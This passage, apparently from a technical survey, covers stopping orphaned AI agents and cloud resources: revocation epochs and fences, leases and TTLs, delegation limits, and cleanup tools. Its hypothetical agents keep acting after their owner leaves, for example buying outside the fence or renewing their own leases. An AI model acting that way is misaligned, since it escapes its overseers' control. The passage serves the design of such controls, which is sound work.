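Walker (1984), in *Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, addressed this problem in Argus, a programming language and system for running programs across a network. Orphans also arise there when somebody deliberately aborts a piece of work. The designers wanted aborts to be quick, so a parent can stop without first tracking down everything it started, and Walker accepted that this made orphans inevitable.

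Argus discards most of what an orphan produces, but Walker argued that orphans can still do harm because they can act on facts that are no longer true. Suppose two machines hold numbers *x* and *y*, which must always be equal, and both are 0. One piece of work reads *x* and sends a request to the machine that holds *y*, but the network delays the request. The system stops waiting and aborts the work. Something else then changes both numbers to 1. When the delayed request arrives, it starts an orphan that still has 0 as the value of *x* but reads 1 for *y*, a combination the program's rules rule out. The orphan might loop forever, print garbage on somebody's screen, or corrupt shared data that Argus does not restore.

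In this example, the orphan did not exist when its parent stopped, so an administrator with a complete list of the processes running at that moment would still have missed it.

Argus dealt with this by having each part of a program keep a list of aborted work and attach the list to every message it sent. Before processing a message, the receiver killed any local work descended from an item on the list. It also discarded the message if the sender was an orphan. The algorithm never misidentified healthy work as an orphan, and it detected orphans before they could read inconsistent data. But the lists were too large, so Walker proposed giving work extendable deadlines so that old entries could be deleted. A later thesis, *Performance Measurement of Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, describes the original algorithm as implemented but impractical, because it attached an unreasonable amount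 of data to messages. The thesis project implemented the deadlines.

Ana's agents lack two things that helped Argus. Every machine in an Argus program followed the same rules, whereas a supplier has no reason to read a list of Ana's cancelled tasks. Also, nobody can erase a delivery of office chairs the way Argus could discard an orphan's unfinished changes to a database.

### A worker with two authorities

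Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address work that crosses several companies' systems. They use the example of a worker that serves two authorities, here called Ana's and Ben's (Ben is a colleague in another office), to explain why two obvious ways of stopping such work are wrong.

Work done under Ana's authority has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. An administrator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token Ana's agent used, and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the message is already in the queue, so the queue's worker can still collect it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

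The administrator might then kill everything that Ana's agent started or used, including the worker. That would prevent the purchase, but it would also end Ben's work, which is still authorized. Leaving the worker running is also risky, because it might complete Ana's purchase under Ben's permission.

Zhu and Wang avoid both mistakes by recording which authority each task is actually using, as well as which others would be sufficient. If either person's authority is enough, the record is

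$$\{\{\text{Ana}\},\{\text{Ben}\}\}$$

and if the task needs both, it is

$$\{\{\text{Ana},\text{Ben}\}\}$$

When Ana's authority ends, a task of the second kind cannot continue. A task of the first kind may continue only after a new authorisation check and a recorded switch to Ben's authority. The switch must not change the remaining operation, and deleting Ana's name from the record does not count as a switch.

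### Retiring the authority and fencing the receivers

Zhu and Wang call their goal "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, such as the one Ana gave A. Quiescence means that no system on an agreed list will accept anything new under that grant, and the record accounts for the relevant actions those systems accepted earlier. Other work may continue, and past purchases are not reversed.

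The procedure starts at the ledger that records grants of authority, each of which has an epoch number. The ledger retires the current epoch, *e*, and moves to *e* + 1. From then on, the issuer no longer creates, passes on or enlarges any authority under epoch *e*. The same step fixes the lists of systems to cover and messages already sent under the old epoch. It does not stop an agent that already holds the old authority.

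Each receiving system must therefore install a fence, a check that refuses anything sent under the retired epoch. The systems cannot all install their fences at the same instant, so one may accept an order after the epoch has ended but before its own fence is ready. It then writes a receipt for that order once the fence is in place. The system uses the sequence of entries in its own log to determine whether the order came before the fence. Unlike Nelson's expiration, this does not require different machines' clocks to agree.

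Next, the procedure accounts for messages in transit. Each message has its own identifier, and the record must show that a listed system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Without this step, two systems could each correctly report that they had no work left while a message, such as Walker's delayed request, was still travelling between them. Comparing the number of messages sent with the number received would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

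A separate verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the required evidence is present and consistent. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something specific still live, such as an open task or an unresolved message. "Indeterminate" means it found nothing live, but some evidence is missing or contradictory. A firm can respond to an indeterminate result by investigating or by isolating the system, but waiting longer does not make the result a success.

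### Shutting down Ana's agents

At Ana's firm, the natural time to start is her last day, when whoever handles her departure would revoke the authority she gave her agents. If the login server already linked each agent's permissions to Ana through a delegation chain, that person would not need to know about A, B or C.

Retirement, like an employment check at each token exchange, would have denied D a token. This works only if every delegation goes through the issuer, as Zhu and Wang assume. If C could narrow its token and pass it on by itself, the issuer could not refuse. D could then have a copy of the old authority, but the ordering system's fence would still reject its orders.

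Suppose the ordering system accepts a last order from C a few minutes before its fence takes effect. The procedure will not undo the purchase, but the firm can see from the receipt that it has bought something, and someone can ask the supplier to cancel. Suppose also that B has been collecting quotes for both Ana and Ben. B can continue with Ben's requests, but it can finish one of Ana's only if Ben's authority covers it and the system records the switch from her authority to his.

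D's search for a missing parcel is harder to close because it involves an agent at a freight company. D and that agent might communicate through A2A, a protocol that lets agents give each other tasks. Cancelling an A2A task only requests an attempt to stop it. For a positive verdict, the freight company would have to supply the task's final state or proof of a fence, along with a record of anything its agent had passed on. If it supplied neither kind of evidence and nothing else showed that the task was still live, the verdict would be indeterminate.

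The nightly price check runs on the server that C rented. If the firm knows about the server, it can put it on the list and ask the server company to switch it off. The firm would also need evidence that no run of the job had left a message waiting elsewhere. But if nobody knows about the server, it won't be on the list, and the verifier could certify the system as "quiescent" while the job is still running.

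The fence would still help, because it checks incoming requests regardless of their source. The nightly job would keep reading prices and the card would keep paying for the server, but orders sent to the firm's ordering system under Ana's old authority would fail. If C could use the card to buy directly from a supplier's website, however, those purchases would bypass the fence. The bank could block the card, but if it sees only the card number, it can't distinguish C's purchases from anyone else's. Blocking the card would stop all of them, which might repeat the mistake of killing the shared worker.

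### Seventeen tests on a local ledger

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the procedure and tested it on 17 cases. All 17 produced the outcome registered for them, but some of those outcomes were failures that the tests were meant to reproduce, so the result does not mean that the procedure stopped 17 agents.

The most informative cases compare three responses to the same late action. In each case, a worker process schedules an action, acknowledges a cancellation, and then submits the action to a receiving system. The receiver accepted the action in both cases that used cancellation alone, and in the one case where the ledger had retired the epoch but the receiver had no fence. It refused the action in both cases where the ledger had retired the epoch and the receiver had a fence. The timing was the same throughout, so the fence made the difference. The fence also worked in one case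 where the ledger restarted and in another where a process was using an out-of-date copy of the records.

In one of the other cases, shared work was allowed to continue under a second authority. Two others had missing evidence and correctly came out as indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered and resealed so that their digital fingerprints matched the false contents.

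This is good evidence that the software follows its design. But the ledger was a set of files, the receiving system was local, and the "actions" were harmless records. The tests made no network requests, spent no money and used no real MCP, A2A or login service. The "remote services" were stand-ins that behaved as Zhu and Wang had specified. The tests therefore provide no evidence about whether a real server company or payment provider would install a fence or return an accurate receipt.

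Zhu and Wang also prove that, under their assumptions, the verifier never wrongly reports quiescence. This holds even if agents ignore a cancellation, start new sub-agents at the last moment or replay old credentials. However, the receiving systems must cooperate, and the list of them must be complete. C's forgotten server makes the list incomplete, so the theorem gives no protection in that case. The only remedy Zhu and Wang offer is to audit the list.

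A system may be on the list but uncooperative. Suppose an outside provider offers no fence, no reliable way to ask whether a task has ended, no enforced expiry, and no other way to observe the result. The provider might have dropped Ana's task or might be about to carry it out, and no verifier that relies on what the firm can observe could tell which. The correct verdict is therefore "indeterminate", and it may remain so indefinitely. Nelson's extermination could also wait forever for an unreachable machine, but here the firm at least learns which system is preventing an answer.

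A provider does not have to answer questions about Ana's task if it can guarantee that the task's authority ends on a fixed date. Zhu and Wang accept enforced expiry as evidence, provided the clock is trustworthy and the limit also covers any work derived from the original task.

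## Time limits that must be renewed

To revoke Ana's authority, someone has to know that she has left and be able to reach every system involved. A time limit requires neither. If A's permission to order supplies expires each day unless somebody extends it, A loses it within a day of the last extension, even if nobody at the firm remembers that A exists. Nelson's expiration method relied on a time limit. A lease adds renewal, so work that people still want can continue.

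### A right that ends in silence

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time, and applies the idea to shared files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original on the server. The server therefore issues a lease with the copy. While the lease lasts, the server must get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file. After the lease expires, the workstation must check with the server before using its copy again.

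Suppose the workstation crashes during a ten-second lease. The server can't get the workstation's approval, so it waits out the ten seconds and then makes the change. This works even if the workstation has only lost its connection, because its own clock shows that the lease has ended. Gray and Cheriton describe this as the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication". A server that has itself crashed can also recover by waiting. It needs to store only the length of the longest lease it has granted, and to delay all changes for that long after it restarts.

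If an agent's access to a system is a lease, nobody has to find the agent to end its access. In the file system, the holder renews the lease, because the danger is that the holder has disappeared. An orphan is still running after its owner has disappeared, so its renewal has to depend on the owner. In many monitoring systems, each worker sends a regular "heartbeat" message to show that it is alive, but an orphan can send these too. OpenClaw's heartbeat doesn't help either, since it wakes an agent whether or not anyone still wants the work.

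Leases also depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may allow a change while the workstation still treats its old copy as current. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. The two clocks can show different times of day, as long as they run at nearly the same rate and the server specifies the lease as a duration.

### How long an orphan keeps its access

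Let a lease last for a time *T*, and let the owner's side renew it every *r*, with each renewal restoring the full term. If the owner vanishes at a random moment, the last renewal happened somewhere between zero and *r* ago, or *r*/2 on average. Ignoring clock error, the orphan keeps its access for

$$T - \frac{r}{2} \text{ on average, and } T \text{ at most}$$

With ten-minute leases renewed every three minutes, an orphan lasts between seven and ten minutes, and 8.5 on average. Renewing more often makes the average slightly longer, because the last renewal is likely to be more recent. Shortening *T* gets rid of orphans sooner.

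Frequent renewal is useful for a different reason, which is that it protects healthy processes from lost messages. If *n* attempts fit into a lease and each fails independently with probability *p*, a healthy process loses its lease with probability

$$p^n$$

A ten-minute lease with renewal attempts after three, six and nine minutes has *n* = 3. If one attempt in a hundred fails, the process loses one lease in a million. Every successful renewal starts a new lease, so each process goes through about 175,000 leases a year. A firm with 1,000 such processes would wrongly end about 170 processes a year.

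Assuming that the attempts fail independently is also optimistic. If the server that grants renewals is down for a little over ten minutes, all the attempts fail together and the firm loses all 1,000 processes. A longer lease or a second server would help, but more attempts would not.

Short leases cost extra traffic, though perhaps less than one would expect. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file *R* times a second under a lease lasting *t* seconds has to contact the server for only a fraction of its reads:

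$$\frac{1}{1+Rt}$$

They measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so a ten-second lease means contacting the server for about one read in ten. The total load on the server was then within 5% of the load with a lease that never ended. These figures come from one workstation recompiling one program, and an AI agent's requests will follow a different pattern. Still, the formula shows that most of the saving comes from the first few seconds of a lease, while the time an orphan can survive keeps growing with *T*.

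### Lifetime limits for travelling agents

In the 1990s, several groups built mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another while running and carried out tasks for their users. A user's home computer might go online only occasionally, so the designers had to consider what would happen to an agent that lost contact with its user.

General Magic sold an early system called Telescript. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes a Telescript agent that resembles C's nightly price check. It travels to a warehouse, waits for a product's price to fall to the level its client wants, and returns when that happens or its time runs out. Every agent carried a permit that could set its maximum lifetime in seconds, its maximum size, and its computation limit, called its allowance. The host software destroyed any agent that exceeded one of these limits. An agent could create others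 only if its permit allowed this, and it had to share its allowance with them.

Telescript limited an agent's lifetime less strictly than its computation. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) measures an agent's age in seconds from its own creation. A new agent's computation allowance had to fit within what its creator had left, but its maximum age could be as long as its creator's maximum. An agent with a one-hour limit could therefore create another with a one-hour limit in its final minute, and the second could do the same. The shrinking allowance would eventually end the chain, but Telescript also let a permit make the allowance unlimited. A running agent could receive more allowance but not more lifetime, so its lifetime was a fixed deadline rather than a renewable lease.

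*A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) proposes giving each mobile agent a renewable budget called energy. The host machine deducts energy for the computing time and services the agent uses, and a smaller amount while the agent sleeps. When the energy runs low, the host alerts the agent, which can message the application that sent it and sleep to make the remainder last. The application decides whether to send more. If the application has gone, no energy arrives and the host ends the agent. A child agent's energy comes out of its parent's. Otherwise, a malicious agent could create a child that slept until the parent ended and then created a child of its own, and so on forever.

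Baumann recognised that this made agents too dependent on their applications. Suppose somebody opens an application every other week to collect what its agents have found. The application would have to run more often just to supply them with energy, or give them so much at the start that the limit would have little effect. There was also no fixed time by which every orphan would be gone, since a sleeping agent uses its energy slowly.

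Baumann and Rothermel (1998), in *The Shadow Approach*, moved renewal to a machine that is always online. The application places a small record there, called a shadow, and its own computer can then disconnect. Each agent has a time-to-live (TTL). When it runs out, the agent's host queries the shadow's machine to check whether the shadow still exists. If it does, the agent normally gets another TTL, and if it doesn't, the host removes the agent. A user can therefore end a group of agents by deleting their shadow, without knowing where they are. The last agent disappears within one TTL plus the time the host allows for a reply. One variant, designed to tolerate longer connection failures, raises the limit to two TTLs.

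The energy method needs a running application to answer, but a shadow can stay in place after everyone has forgotten it. If Ana left without deleting her shadow, her agents could keep renewing for as long as that machine stayed up.

### A chain of ten-minute leases

An agent that starts other agents can also give them leases that outlast its own. Suppose Ana's office computer renews agent A's lease, A renews C's, and C renews D's. Each lease lasts ten minutes, and the computer renews A's for the last time at 12:00.

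| Agent | Last renewal | Ends if each level renews independently | Ends if no lease may outlast its parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00, by Ana's computer | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| C | Just before 12:10, by A | 12:20 | 12:10 |
| D | Just before 12:20, by C | 12:30 | 12:10 |

The last renewal times for C and D apply to the independent case. With *k* levels, the last agent can survive for *kT*. If each level renews independently every three minutes, D lasts 25.5 minutes on average.

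Requiring that a child's TTL be no greater than its parent's works only if the TTL is an absolute expiry time. A's is then 12:10, so neither C nor D can have a later one. If the TTL is a duration, all three agents have a TTL of ten minutes, which obeys the rule, but D can still run until 12:30. Telescript's rule for lifetimes had this weakness.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent to permissions that every link in its delegation chain holds and that have not expired. This rule should give the second result, in which D's authority lapses at 12:10 with A's, whatever D's own token allows. But the system that receives D's requests would have to check the whole chain each time. Under the token exchange standard, that system disregards the earlier agents, so the login server would instead need to find the earliest expiry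 in the chain and write it into D's token.

Capping leases this way causes trouble in long chains. Just before A's next renewal, A has seven minutes left, so that is all it can give C. Just before C's next renewal, C may have four minutes left to give D. D then has time for one renewal attempt instead of three. An agent below D might get one minute, which is less than the interval between renewals, and would end even though nothing had gone wrong. In general, the agent at level *k* can count on only

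$$T-(k-1)r$$

Baumann and Rothermel avoid this by having every agent renew with the shadow instead of with its parent. A new agent starts with only the time its parent has left, which prevents the Telescript trick. After that, it gets a full TTL. If the shadow disappears at 12:00, no agent has more than ten minutes left, plus the time its host waits for an answer, however deep the chain. The machines' clocks don't need to show the same time either, because a parent passes on its remaining time rather than a clock reading.

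### What expires when a TTL runs out

Current agent protocols also use the term TTL, sometimes for something quite different. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) describes an experimental feature for slow work such as batch processing. The server gives the requester a task ID, which the requester uses later to ask for the result. An earlier proposal, also titled *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), let the server choose how long results would remain available after the work was complete. In the later definition, the TTL starts when the task is created and can be unlimited.

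The C# library for the Model Context Protocol describes the TTL as a "retention duration". Once it has passed, the server may delete the task and its results, whatever state the task is in. The server may also replace the TTL the requester asked for with one of its own. This definition doesn't require the server to stop the work. Suppose C requests a search of suppliers with a one-hour TTL, and the search takes two hours. After the first hour, the server may delete the record while the search is still running. C could then no longer use the task ID to check on the search or cancel it, which could make an orphaned search harder to find.

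The main Model Context Protocol specification no longer includes tasks, which should return as a separate extension, according to *Tasks*, the protocol's guide for Python programmers. The protocol's proposal for that extension, *Tasks Extension*, calls the 2025 version a stopgap. The extension still measures the TTL from a task's creation and allows an unlimited TTL.

An expiring access token is much closer to a lease, because the system receiving C's orders refuses them once the token expires. But login servers often also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets a program get new access tokens with no person present. An agent that lost its owner a year ago can therefore still be getting new access tokens.

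### A long authorisation that issues short ones

C's nightly job runs while Ana is asleep, so it can't wait for her to sign in. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) addresses this problem with AgentBound, a design for software that checks an agent's actions before they reach outside systems.

The owner signs a "standing delegation", which names the agent, its maximum permissions, its schedule and a fixed end date. The agent can't act on this document directly. Before each run, AgentBound uses it to issue a short-lived "task delegation" with permissions limited to that run. The task delegation also refers to the current version of the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules for the agent's behaviour. If Ana changed the rules on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run would follow the new ones without her having to authorise the agent again.

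AgentBound renews the short permissions automatically, but the long authorisation needs the owner's signature. If Ana signs a one-year authorisation and leaves after a month, AgentBound could go on issuing fresh permissions every night for the remaining eleven months. The short life of each permission limits what a thief could do with a stolen one, but the orphaned process could still run until the long authorisation expires or someone revokes it.

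The earlier arithmetic also applies to this end date. If a person renews an authorisation only when it is about to expire, the renewal interval equals the lease (*r* = *T*) and the average orphan lasts for *T*/2, which is six months for a one-year delegation and 45 days for a 90-day one.

The constitution might reveal a missing owner sooner, because AgentBound can hold an action until a human approves it. If Ana's rules required her approval for orders above a certain amount, those orders would pile up after she left, and somebody might ask why. Orders below the limit would continue, as would anything C could buy without going through AgentBound, such as the server it rented on the company card. Kaul and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover actions taken outside AgentBound, and they have not yet published test results.

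### Keeping renewal out of the agent's hands

Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation that avoids delays by extending its leases before they run out also keeps extending them while nobody is using the files. This is harmless, but the renewals show only that the machine is switched on. An orphaned process that can extend its own lease will likewise keep it indefinitely.

Baumann required that the system, not the agent, decide whether an agent is an orphan. The agent may ask for more time but can't grant it. This separation is harder to maintain with an AI agent that works through its owner's accounts. If the firm emails Ana a renewal link and C can read her mail, C may click the link because handling routine messages is part of its job. Requiring a signature made with a key that C can't use, as AgentBound assumes, would prevent this.

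Even if C doesn't have the key, another program, such as a shadow or a script on Ana's office computer, might keep renewing on her behalf after she has gone. The easiest remedy is to check a fact about the owner at each renewal. The login server could refuse to renew anything for a closed account, and Baumann and Rothermel let a shadow decide case by case whether to extend an agent's life. This works when Ana resigns, but not when she still works at the firm and has forgotten about A, because her account is still open. In that case, a person has to confirm from time to time that the work is still wanted.

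A firm with 1,000 agents on 90-day leases would send its employees about 4,000 renewal requests a year, and busy employees would probably approve many of them unread. It would be better to ask often about agents that can spend money and rarely about those that only read public web pages. Gray and Cheriton's server could likewise set a different term for each file and each workstation. Someone on a two-week holiday could miss three reminder emails in a row, so at least one should go to a colleague.

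### When the time runs out at a bad moment

C might reserve some stock and lose its authority before it can pay or cancel. Telescript had two protections against this kind of accident. First, an agent could set itself a stricter temporary limit, and the host would notify the agent instead of destroying it when it reached that limit. White's shopping agent allows itself 90% of its time and computation for shopping and keeps 10% for getting home. Second, when the host did terminate an agent, it first interrupted the agent's unfinished operations so that objects belonging to others could return to a consistent state. The owners of those objects supplied the resources for this because the agent had none left. General Magic said the aim was to protect everything the agent was involved with but did not own.

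C could follow the shopping agent's example by starting no new purchases in the last minute of a ten-minute lease and using that minute to pay for or cancel whatever it had reserved. The minute comes out of the lease, so an orphan can still last no more than ten minutes. If a single operation takes longer than the whole lease, C would have to renew along the way, or the firm would have to divide the operation into steps that are safe to leave unfinished.

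Some effects outlast the credential that produced them. When D's token expires, a supplier may already be packing its order. The server that C rented by the month will keep running, because the server company doesn't check the firm's tokens. A script like the ones Ash left behind may not need a token. For the server, at least, the firm could meet Zhu and Wang's condition that a limit cover derived work by letting C rent only for fixed, prepaid periods that end no later than C's authority. Deliveries don't expire, so it's better for D to ask before buying. In AgentBound, the receiving site declares how risky and reversible each kind of action is, and the owner's rules could require approval for anything the firm can't undo.

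### Services that must not stop

A missed renewal has much worse consequences if the agent runs the payroll or monitors the temperature of a vaccine freezer. The shadow method is a poor fit for such work because a host can't distinguish a deleted shadow from one on a machine it can't reach. After several failed attempts to reach a shadow, the host treats it as deleted and ends its agents. Baumann and Rothermel acknowledge that their method handles lasting faults badly, and they planned to investigate keeping copies of the shadow on several machines. Baumann had earlier suggested combining the two methods. If the shadow became unreachable, the agent would receive a limited amount of energy and could either keep working in case the connection returned or sleep until it did.

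The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, in effect granted leases that never ended. If its server lost contact with a workstation, it let other people change the files anyway. The workstation kept using copies that might be out of date, though a check every ten minutes limited how long this could last. Gray and Cheriton thought a short lease would have been better for files, but a freezer monitor is far safer running on slightly outdated instructions than not running.

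For a service like this, a missed renewal could raise an alarm and make a named deputy responsible while the work continued. The firm could also withdraw nonessential permissions, so that the monitor could still send warnings but not order spare parts. If the deputy has left too, the monitor will keep running until somebody finds it another way.

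## Finding and removing orphaned cloud resources

Firms were looking for forgotten machines long before they had AI agents, mainly to save money. They now do much of this searching in the cloud, where they rent computing power and storage from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Starting a rented server takes one request, often from a script. Nobody has to sign for a delivery or find room for the machine, so few people know that it exists.

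### Why a bill doesn't lead to an owner

Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources 'Janitor Monkey' AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) quotes two Netflix engineers who gave ordinary examples of how cloud resources become orphaned. Someone launches a new version of an application and forgets to delete the servers running the old one, or stops using a server but keeps its disk, which the provider bills separately. Accounts can also be orphaned, as when a contractor's login stays active after the contract ends.

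Domain records are easy to miss because they often belong to a different team. A record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, might direct visitors from shop.example.com to a rented server. If one team gives up the server without telling the team that maintains the record, the record still points to the old server. Engineers call this a dangling record. According to *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020), the short life of cloud resources makes such records more common, and the records can persist indefinitely.

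At Ana's firm, the people who pay for C's server can't tell whether it matters, and anyone who could tell never sees the bill. NRDC's *The Case of the Zombie Servers* says the remedy for this kind of problem lies mostly in management practices, information flows and incentives, and less in technology.

An inventory can fail in the same way. *A Cloud-native Agile approach to cyber platform prototyping and integration for astronomy* (2025) describes a research cluster that accumulated many virtual machines with no ownership information. Some had eight processors and about 1,000 gigabytes of storage attached. The administrators knew the machines' sizes but not whom to ask about them. An "owner" field would have helped only while somebody kept it up to date, as with an agent's sponsor.

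### Servers that did nothing for six months

The best-known estimates of waste are about ten years old. *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) found that some 30% of about 4,000 servers at five facilities had done no useful computing for six months. The follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), added seven facilities. Software from TSO Logic took readings every five minutes. A server was "comatose" if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months, and "idle" if it was active, but less than 5% of the time.

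Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* describes data on more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines. At the new facilities, 23% of physical servers were comatose, and pooling them with the original 2014 sample gave 25%. About 30% of virtual machines were also comatose, although many people in the industry had expected virtualisation to solve the problem.

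Koomey and Taylor warn against precise conclusions from samples this small, and the facilities were not randomly selected. The published method lists 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals for the six months, but that many intervals cover only 60 days, so it is unclear how long the readings ran.

The most encouraging result was at the four original facilities that stayed in the study. Once their managers had seen the figures, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% in a year, so most of these servers could evidently be removed once someone checked them.

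None of this measures how many servers were orphans, because the software recorded activity, not ownership. Some comatose servers probably had owners who were keeping them as spares. With AI agents, the more worrying error is missing an orphan because it is active. If C's price check takes half an hour a night, it fills two of the day's 96 intervals, or about 2%. The server would count as idle, not comatose, even though nobody at the firm knows about it. An orphan that worked around the clock would look like a server in normal use.

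### Names that strangers took over

Outsiders can look for dangling records without a firm's help because DNS is public. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier surveys, which found from 467 dangling records in 2016 to more than 700,000 in 2018. The surveys covered very different sets of names, so the difference is not evidence of growth.

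The surveys also had to decide when a server was gone, and several took a lack of reply as proof. Frieß and colleagues tested this on cloud-hosted names that were certainly in use, because hijackers were using them. Only 72% answered a ping, a test of whether a machine is reachable, while 89% answered a request for the web page. A firm that used pings to find dead servers would also mistake some live ones for dead.

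Earlier work had shown that strangers could take over dangling names, but had not shown it happening. Frieß and colleagues began monitoring 1.5 million cloud-hosted names in January 2020 and were monitoring 3.1 million after three years. They downloaded the pages weekly, looked for groups of unrelated sites that changed in similar ways, and inspected the changes by hand. They found 20,904 hijacks affecting 17,698 names, about 0.6% of those monitored. Nearly a third of the Fortune 500 companies had at least one hijacked name. More than a third of the hijacked names stayed hijacked for over 65 days.

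About three-quarters of the hijacked pages used the old site's reputation to raise other pages in search results, mostly for gambling. The hijacked pages contained almost no malware. The method depends on recognising visible content, so it would miss a hijacker who published nothing unusual, and the true total is probably higher.

Every hijack the study found involved a name the original customer had chosen. If a firm chose "example" for its website on Microsoft's Azure cloud and later deleted the site, a stranger could register "example" and receive the firm's visitors. The study found no hijacks of numerical addresses that the provider had assigned at random, where a stranger would have had to keep renting servers in the hope of getting the right address.

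### Eight million requests for deleted files

Programs can keep sending requests to a cloud resource after it is deleted. Beginning in November 2024, the security company watchTowr searched software, documentation and websites for references to deleted "buckets", the named storage areas in Amazon's S3 service. It registered about 150 of the names and logged the incoming requests. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports more than eight million requests in two months, at a cost of a little over $400. They came from the networks of governments, armed forces, banks and universities, among others, and many were for software updates or virtual machine images.

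Whoever held those bucket names could have replied with altered files. Some requesters would have rejected them because their update tools check cryptographic signatures, but others apparently checked nothing. watchTowr, which sells software for finding such exposures, picked names that looked interesting, so its results show that some deleted buckets still receive a great many requests, but not how many deleted buckets receive any.

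Two cases show how long the requests can last. An open-source project removed one bucket from its instructions in March 2015, and requests for its programs were still arriving nine years later. Another bucket had belonged to Houseparty, a social network whose app stopped working in 2021. Requests for its files still came from almost 3,000 network addresses. The app's update checker sent some of these requests, so copies of the app were still checking for new versions.

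### From inventory to deletion

Netflix automated its own search with Janitor Monkey, one of a family of tools for its rented servers (Netflix, 2011). Computerworld sums up the tool's procedure as "mark, notify, delete". Ana's firm could use a more cautious, seven-step procedure to look for C's server.

The first step is an inventory, which has to draw on several sources because each is incomplete. The login server has a record of A, and the cloud provider can list everything in the firm's official account. C's server appears in neither, but the charge for it appears on a card statement.

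Next, the firm looks up an owner. It can check the recorded name, then the account that created the resource, then whoever used it last. Somebody then has to confirm that the person still works there and recognises the resource, because the search would turn up Ana's name even though she has left.

The next step is an inactivity test, which should differ by type of resource. Janitor Monkey flagged a disk that had not been attached to any server for 30 days. Its replacement, Swabbie, can require several signs of inactivity at once. One example rule selects a server group only if it is empty and has been disabled for more than 45 days.

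Sending a warning before deletion gives any remaining owner a chance to object. Janitor Monkey normally sent an email two days before deletion. The recipient could exempt the resource or delete it immediately, and if they did nothing, Janitor Monkey deleted it. Orphaned resources have to be deleted without a reply because they have no owner to give one, but an owner on a week's holiday could miss a two-day warning. *Swabbie* adds a second check just before deletion and keeps anything that no longer meets the rule for deletion.

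Netflix reported that Janitor Monkey had deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year. This shows that automatic cleanup was practical at a large company, but its safety is hard to judge without a count of mistaken deletions.

The published accounts of Janitor Monkey describe no step between notice and deletion. Doctor Monkey, another tool in the same family, took faulty servers out of service and gave their owners time to investigate before terminating the servers. A firm can similarly suspend an orphaned resource by switching off the server, blocking access to the storage or disabling the account, while keeping the data, settings and name. It then waits to see whether anyone needs the resource before deleting anything.

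### What a mistaken deletion costs

An inactivity test that seems good can still flag more live resources than orphans. Suppose a firm has 10,000 cloud resources, of which 2% are orphans, and its test flags 90% of the orphans and 5% of the live resources. The test then flags 180 orphans and 490 live resources, so if the firm deleted everything on the list, most of what it deleted would be resources that people still need.

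In general, if a fraction *p* of resources are orphans and the test flags a fraction *s* of orphans and *f* of live resources, the live share of the list is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+sp}$$

In the example, 73% of the resources on the list are live. If a quarter of all the resources were orphans, the same test would produce a list that was only 14% live. A successful cleanup therefore makes the next one riskier, because orphans are rarer the second time and the test is no more accurate.

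Now suppose that 90% of the owners of live resources respond to a notice, and that suspending the resources whose owners don't respond brings complaints about 90% of those still in use.

| Deletion after | Orphans deleted | Live resources deleted | Live share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivity test only | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| Test and notice | 180 | 49 | 21% |
| Test, notice and suspension | 180 | About 5 | 3% |

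If each orphan costs $600 a year and each mistaken deletion costs $10,000 in lost data and repairs, removing the orphans saves $108,000 a year. The mistakes cost $4.9 million with the test alone and $490,000 with notice. With suspension, they cost about $50,000, plus $22,000 if each of the 44 temporary interruptions costs $500. Only the procedure with suspension saves money in its first year. These prices are invented, but the ranking will hold wherever restoring a suspended resource is much cheaper than recreating a deleted one.

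The table is too optimistic because it treats the checks as independent. A backup server for emergencies shows no activity, may belong to somebody who ignores automated emails, and will draw no complaints if it is shut off during a quiet month. All three checks could therefore mark it as orphaned, and nobody would notice it was gone until an emergency. The waiting period should be longer than the longest normal gap between uses, or the firm should exempt such resources by name.

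Some commercial tools reflect this caution. ServiceNow's *Unused resources* lets customers choose between powering off a resource and terminating it. Kion's *Delete Sandbox Orphaned Resources* offers scheduled deletion for sandboxes, where people experiment, but Kion advises against using it in production. Suspension can also cause harm, as the vaccine freezer shows, so a person should approve it for anything that protects health or safety.

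### Deleting a parent and what depends on it

Janitor Monkey had to rely on disuse to identify resources that nobody needed. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, instead records which objects depend on which. An object called a ReplicaSet keeps a chosen number of copies of a program running, each in a "pod". Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains that each pod has an owner reference containing the ReplicaSet's name and unique identifier.

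When somebody deletes the ReplicaSet, Kubernetes normally deletes its pods too, whereas Unix usually lets child processes outlive their parents. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two kinds of cascading deletion. In background deletion, the default, the system removes the owner immediately and cleans up the dependants afterwards. In foreground deletion, the system marks the owner, deletes the dependants it knows about, and removes the owner last, so an administrator can see that the work is unfinished. The system may miss a dependant created during the deletion, much like the delayed request in Walker's example, and remove the owner anyway.

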